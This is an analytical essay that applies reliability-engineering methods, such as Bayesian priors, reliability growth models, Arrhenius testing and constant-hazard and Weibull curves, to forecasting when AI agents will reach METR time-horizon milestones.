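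A confident prior shortens the test only by substituting prior belief for test hours. With a = 1, the median time to failure after a test of t hours is b + t. To get a median of a million hours from a thousand-hour test, an observer needs b = 999,000, which means their median was already 999,000 hours before the test began.

The same formula gives odd answers for AI. Simon and Newell were already predicting great things for computers in 1958, and 68 years later there is no agreed case of AGI. A flat prior gives even odds that AGI will take at least another 68 years, and a 10% chance that it will take more than another 600. Each further year without AGI would move the median date two years later, because the time elapsed and the median wait would each grow by a year.

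Forecasting this way would be a mistake because the formula assumes one system with one unchanging rate. The computers that failed to reach AGI in the 1960s provide almost no evidence about the models of 2026. But the calculation does show that a long absence of success is weak evidence that a milestone is remote, even under assumptions that favour this inference.

### Old products and new ones

Engineers can learn about a new product from earlier ones if they are similar. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, call two products similar if an observer who has not yet seen them run has no view about which will prove more reliable. Their actual reliabilities may differ, but both come from the same distribution. Pumps from one production line are similar in this sense, but successive AI models are not, since developers release a new model largely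 because they expect it to do better.

Even for similar products, Littlewood and Wright find that an excellent record adds only modestly to confidence in the next product. The number of products limits that confidence, however long each has run. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that all of a company's programs are sound or that half of them have a serious flaw. After five sound programs, the first possibility is 32 times as likely as the second. The next program still has about a 1.5% chance of a serious flaw, even if the first five ran for millions of hours. That chance is far too high for a system that should fail less than once in a billion hours.

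AI data are lopsided in the same way. METR's January release covers thousands of attempts but only a couple of dozen AI systems, mostly from a few companies.

The best reply is that engineers do forecast the reliability of systems that change. While programmers remove faults from a program, reliability growth models use the intervals between failures to predict how long it will run before the next one. Littlewood and Strigini show results for a military-style command and control system:

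| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, total testing grew almost 12-fold, but the time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and programmers fix them first. The remaining faults take longer and longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

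METR's trend is a similar exercise, so a changing population does not by itself rule out a forecast. Littlewood and Strigini call their own methods sophisticated extrapolation and trust them only for modest targets, under conditions like those already observed. AI forecasters lack a comparable account of why progress should slow down or speed up. They have proposed possible causes, such as limits on computing power or AI's contribution to research, but don't agree on how much each matters.

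### What counts, and who finds out

Engineers have to choose what to count. For flight controls, Littlewood and Strigini suggest counting failures per flight instead of per hour, because most of the danger comes at take-off and landing. For air traffic control, total time out of service is a poor measure, because many short outages are probably more dangerous than a few long ones. Once engineers have chosen a measure, though, different people examining the same log should get roughly the same number.

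The more distant AI milestones do not yet have a settled meaning. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system can do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no exchanges with a person, so its measurements do not distinguish between the two. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and a system can reach a one-month horizon in one field years before it does in another.

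A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by predicting a score on a fixed test, which is as easy to check as a pump failure. But people usually care about the score as a sign of something else, and scores on one test are a poor guide to scores on another. The forum post *interpreting the metr time horizons post* gives an example from a chart of old benchmark results. In 2013, someone could have used the chart to estimate speech recognition scores for 2015, but not to foresee that reading comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016. The post adds that nobody can forecast the scores of much later systems on tests that would challenge them, because those tests don't exist yet.

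AI forecasters get quick feedback on short-range predictions. Someone who predicts the next AI model's horizon learns the answer within months, whereas an engineer who estimates the probability of a one-in-a-million failure may never find out whether the estimate was right. Software engineers use such feedback to choose among reliability growth models. Littlewood and Strigini report that no such model is reliably best and that nobody can pick the right one for a program in advance. Engineers therefore use several models to predict the same program's failures and rely on those that predict well. AI forecasters could compare growth curves in this way at every release. They would learn which curve predicts the next step, but not how it behaves ten doublings later.

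### Extrapolation with a physical law

In accelerated life testing, engineers run a component under unusually harsh conditions so that it fails sooner, then calculate how long it would last in normal use. This is extrapolation, since they may never observe a failure under normal conditions, but it can work well.

Many electronic parts wear out through chemical reactions that follow the Arrhenius law, in which the reaction rate is proportional to e^(−E/kT). T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy, roughly the energy needed to start the reaction. For E = 0.7 electronvolts, the reaction runs about 78 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C. A 1,000-hour test at 125 °C is therefore equivalent to about 78,000 hours, or almost nine years, at 55 °C.

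The law still leaves some uncertainty. If E is really 0.6, the factor is 42 and the 1,000-hour test represents less than five years of ordinary use. The error could be worse if a different process causes failures at normal temperatures. If that process has an activation energy of 0.3, the test represents only about nine months. Engineers therefore examine the failed parts to see whether they failed the way parts do in ordinary use.

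The analogy fails even within reliability engineering, because AI agents are software and this method doesn't work for software. A metal part under slightly more load usually behaves slightly worse, but a program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next. According to Littlewood and Strigini, programs fail because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because an identifiable stress became too high. They regard "stress testing" of software mainly as a way to find bugs. They also saw no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, and concluded in 1993 that nobody could validate extreme reliability for complex software.

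AI does have regularities that resemble a physical law. Scaling laws describe how a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as developers increase computing power, training data and model size. A common form is

L = L₀ + A/C^α,

where C is computing power and L₀, A and α come from fitting the curve to smaller training runs. Developers can then predict the loss of a much larger run before paying for it.

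Scaling laws are a real counterpart to accelerated testing. Their constants come from experiments, as do the activation energies that engineers use. But an Arrhenius calculation gives the engineer the failure rate they wanted, while a scaling law predicts loss and a milestone concerns completed work. Forecasting a milestone therefore takes a second step from loss to, say, the chance of finishing a month-long project, and there is no established law for that step. Developers also change how they train models, and a curve fitted to one method may not describe the next.

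A similar gap affects task length, the closest thing in METR's data to a measured stress. Nguyen and Fithian add that if the relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI changed on longer tasks, checks on a straight-line model would not detect the change. A simple law for how success declines with task length would help close that gap.

### A constant hazard for AI agents

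Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed such a law. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate: for every minute that a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of failing. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life.

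If a task were a chain of small steps, each with the same risk of an error the agent cannot recover from, doubling the task's length would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so working a second day would not extend its one-day horizon to two days.

Under the same law, the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is h · ln p/ln 0.5, where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

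In 2025, the evidence for exponential curves was encouraging but rough. Ord drew them over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25, all below the prediction.

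People's success rates departed much further from a constant hazard. They were about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on tasks of 12 hours. Ord's paper gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard rate at 12 hours, but a constant hazard squares the success rate each time task length doubles, and three doublings from 50% give 0.4%.

Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to reconcile with a constant hazard. On METR's original suite, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard would give a ratio of 0.32, which would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. In a comment below *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a METR researcher gives an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what is probably the same model in later data. METR reported a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on its newer suite, so the ratio there would be 0.13, still well below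 0.32.

Part of the gap may come from how METR draws its curve. METR explains in a note that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, and better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks also lower it. When METR counted these failures as successes for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. Together with the fall in the 50% horizon, this raises the ratio from about 0.1 to above 0.2, closer to Ord's prediction but still below it.

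### Easy and hard tasks

Another explanation, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote, is that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, and a mixture of constant hazards does not look like a constant hazard.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the 40% of tasks that are hard for it and 18 hours on the 60% that are easy.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success |
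|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 79% | 99% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 98% | 79% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 93% | 58% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 73% | 44% |

Overall success falls by 21 percentage points over the first half-hour of task length, then takes another hour and a half to fall by 21 more. The hazard of each task stays constant, although the slower decline makes it look as though an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived for half an hour. The decline slows because the agent is failing nearly all the hard tasks by two hours, so extra length mostly reduces its success on the easy ones. The 80% horizon is 28 minutes and the 50% horizon is 286 minutes, a ratio of 0.10, similar to that of Opus 4.5.

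Reliability engineers found the same effect in software. To guard against design faults, several teams can write separate versions of a program, hoping that the versions will seldom fail together. Littlewood and Strigini explain why even independently written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

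In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the constant hazard in favour of the Weibull curve, e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and declines as the task continues if k is lower. In fits to METR's data, k was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

A mixture of tasks can produce such values even when the hazard of each task is constant. In the example above, a Weibull curve through the two horizons has a k of about 0.49. The Weibull curve also does not fit better than METR's logistic curve. When METR tested several curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, the Weibull did about as well as most versions of the logistic curve, and the best was a logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI system.

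Zhao shows that better measurements of the same kind could not settle the question. Some mixture of constant hazards exactly reproduces METR's curve whenever its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Even mixtures of tasks with rising hazards can reproduce it.

Repeated attempts at the same task can separate some of these possibilities. If a task has a constant hazard λ, the chance that two independent attempts both succeed is e^(−λt) · e^(−λt), which equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long. This also holds for averages over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. In the example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 58% of the time, the same as a single attempt at a two-hour task. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard, both attempts would succeed 46% of the time.

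The matching task would be more than twice as long if the hazard declined, and less than twice as long if it rose. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, the main analyses did not clearly point to a decline for any AI system. Comparisons between attempts from separate batches pointed to a rise for all five leading systems in the original release and three of five in the newer one. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading systems gave a clear result.

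These findings rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with these data. Attempts might fail together for reasons unrelated to the task. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent, but this could reflect either differences between tasks or a shared cause of failure. Hard tasks may also be more common among long tasks than among short ones.

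The test also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If difficulty for AI grows faster than the time a human needs, the result would look the same even if no agent became more error-prone as it worked. Zhao, the preprint's sole author, reports personally checking the proofs and results, but AI assistants did much of the mathematics and both wrote and checked the code. The preprint recommends giving agents the same task at several lengths, with several attempts at each length.

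### From 50% to 99% success

The choice of curve makes little difference near the measured horizons but a lot beyond them. The next table uses the figures for Opus 4.5 on the original suite. The Weibull and METR's curve pass through both measured horizons, the mixture comes close to them, and the constant hazard matches only the 50% horizon. The last column shows the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the 99% horizon reaching the same length, if horizons were to double every 131 days and the curve kept its shape.

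| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 2.2 years |
| Mixture of easy and hard tasks | 28 minutes | 1 minute | 2.9 years |
| METR's logistic curve | 27 minutes | 7 seconds | 4.1 years |
| Weibull | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 4.6 years |

The three curves that match at the measured horizons give 99% horizons ranging from 2.5 seconds to a minute. Ord reports a larger gap between two of them, with a Weibull 99% horizon one-twentieth of METR's. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible, but thinks the main lesson is that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

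The very short horizons probably reflect the curves more than Opus 4.5's ability. They imply that the model fails one in a hundred tasks that would take a person only a few seconds. Some of these failures may come from faulty tasks or unclear instructions. METR warns in its note that if such faults capped every model's success rate at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. That number is plausible because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, which range from about a second to 30 hours long.

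Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives separate estimates for tasks of typical difficulty for their length and tasks drawn at random. The estimate for random tasks is roughly ten times lower, because hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it. For a model that is probably Opus 4.5, METR's researcher reads the results as about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's own estimate of 42 minutes.

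METR's researchers reply that their curve already averages over the tasks METR happened to use. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the reanalysis treats errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

For a milestone that requires dependable work, such as leaving an AI system in charge of a critical process, the date therefore depends on a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

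### What carries over

Checking experts on known cases carries over to AI better than the failure rates do. Before seeing the curve fitted to Opus 4.5, Ord was quite sure that its k would be closer to the human value, because the model did so well at 50% success and only moderately at 80%. The estimate turned out to be similar to that of other AI systems, and Ord published both the expectation and the fact that it was wrong. A list of such predictions, made before the results and scored afterwards, gives others a record by which to judge a forecaster, though it wouldn't show that the forecaster is right about month-long projects.

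Engineers also state the conditions under which they tested a component, and AI forecasts should too. METR's suite consists of self-contained software tasks of up to 30 hours, and its data can't support confident estimates at a 99% success rate. A forecast that AI will reliably run month-long team projects goes beyond the data in task length, reliability and kind of work. A reader told only that the forecast extends METR's trend would notice at most the difference in task length.

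Outside the tested conditions, intervals should become wider, and a single fitted curve will not widen them enough. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's data about equally well. For two of them, the reanalysis gives these 95% intervals for the dates at which the 50% horizon reaches each length:

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
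| Accelerating (quadratic) | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Range covering both | March 2027 to May 2029 | July 2028 to October 2033 |

For the one-month horizon, the combined range is 26 months wide, compared with 14 for the exponential alone. For the 125-year horizon, it is 63 months wide, compared with 28. According to the reanalysis, all its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human task times as exact. A third curve, which levels off, almost never reaches either horizon. A forecaster who gives that curve any real weight cannot name a latest date, and should state the chance that the milestone never arrives.
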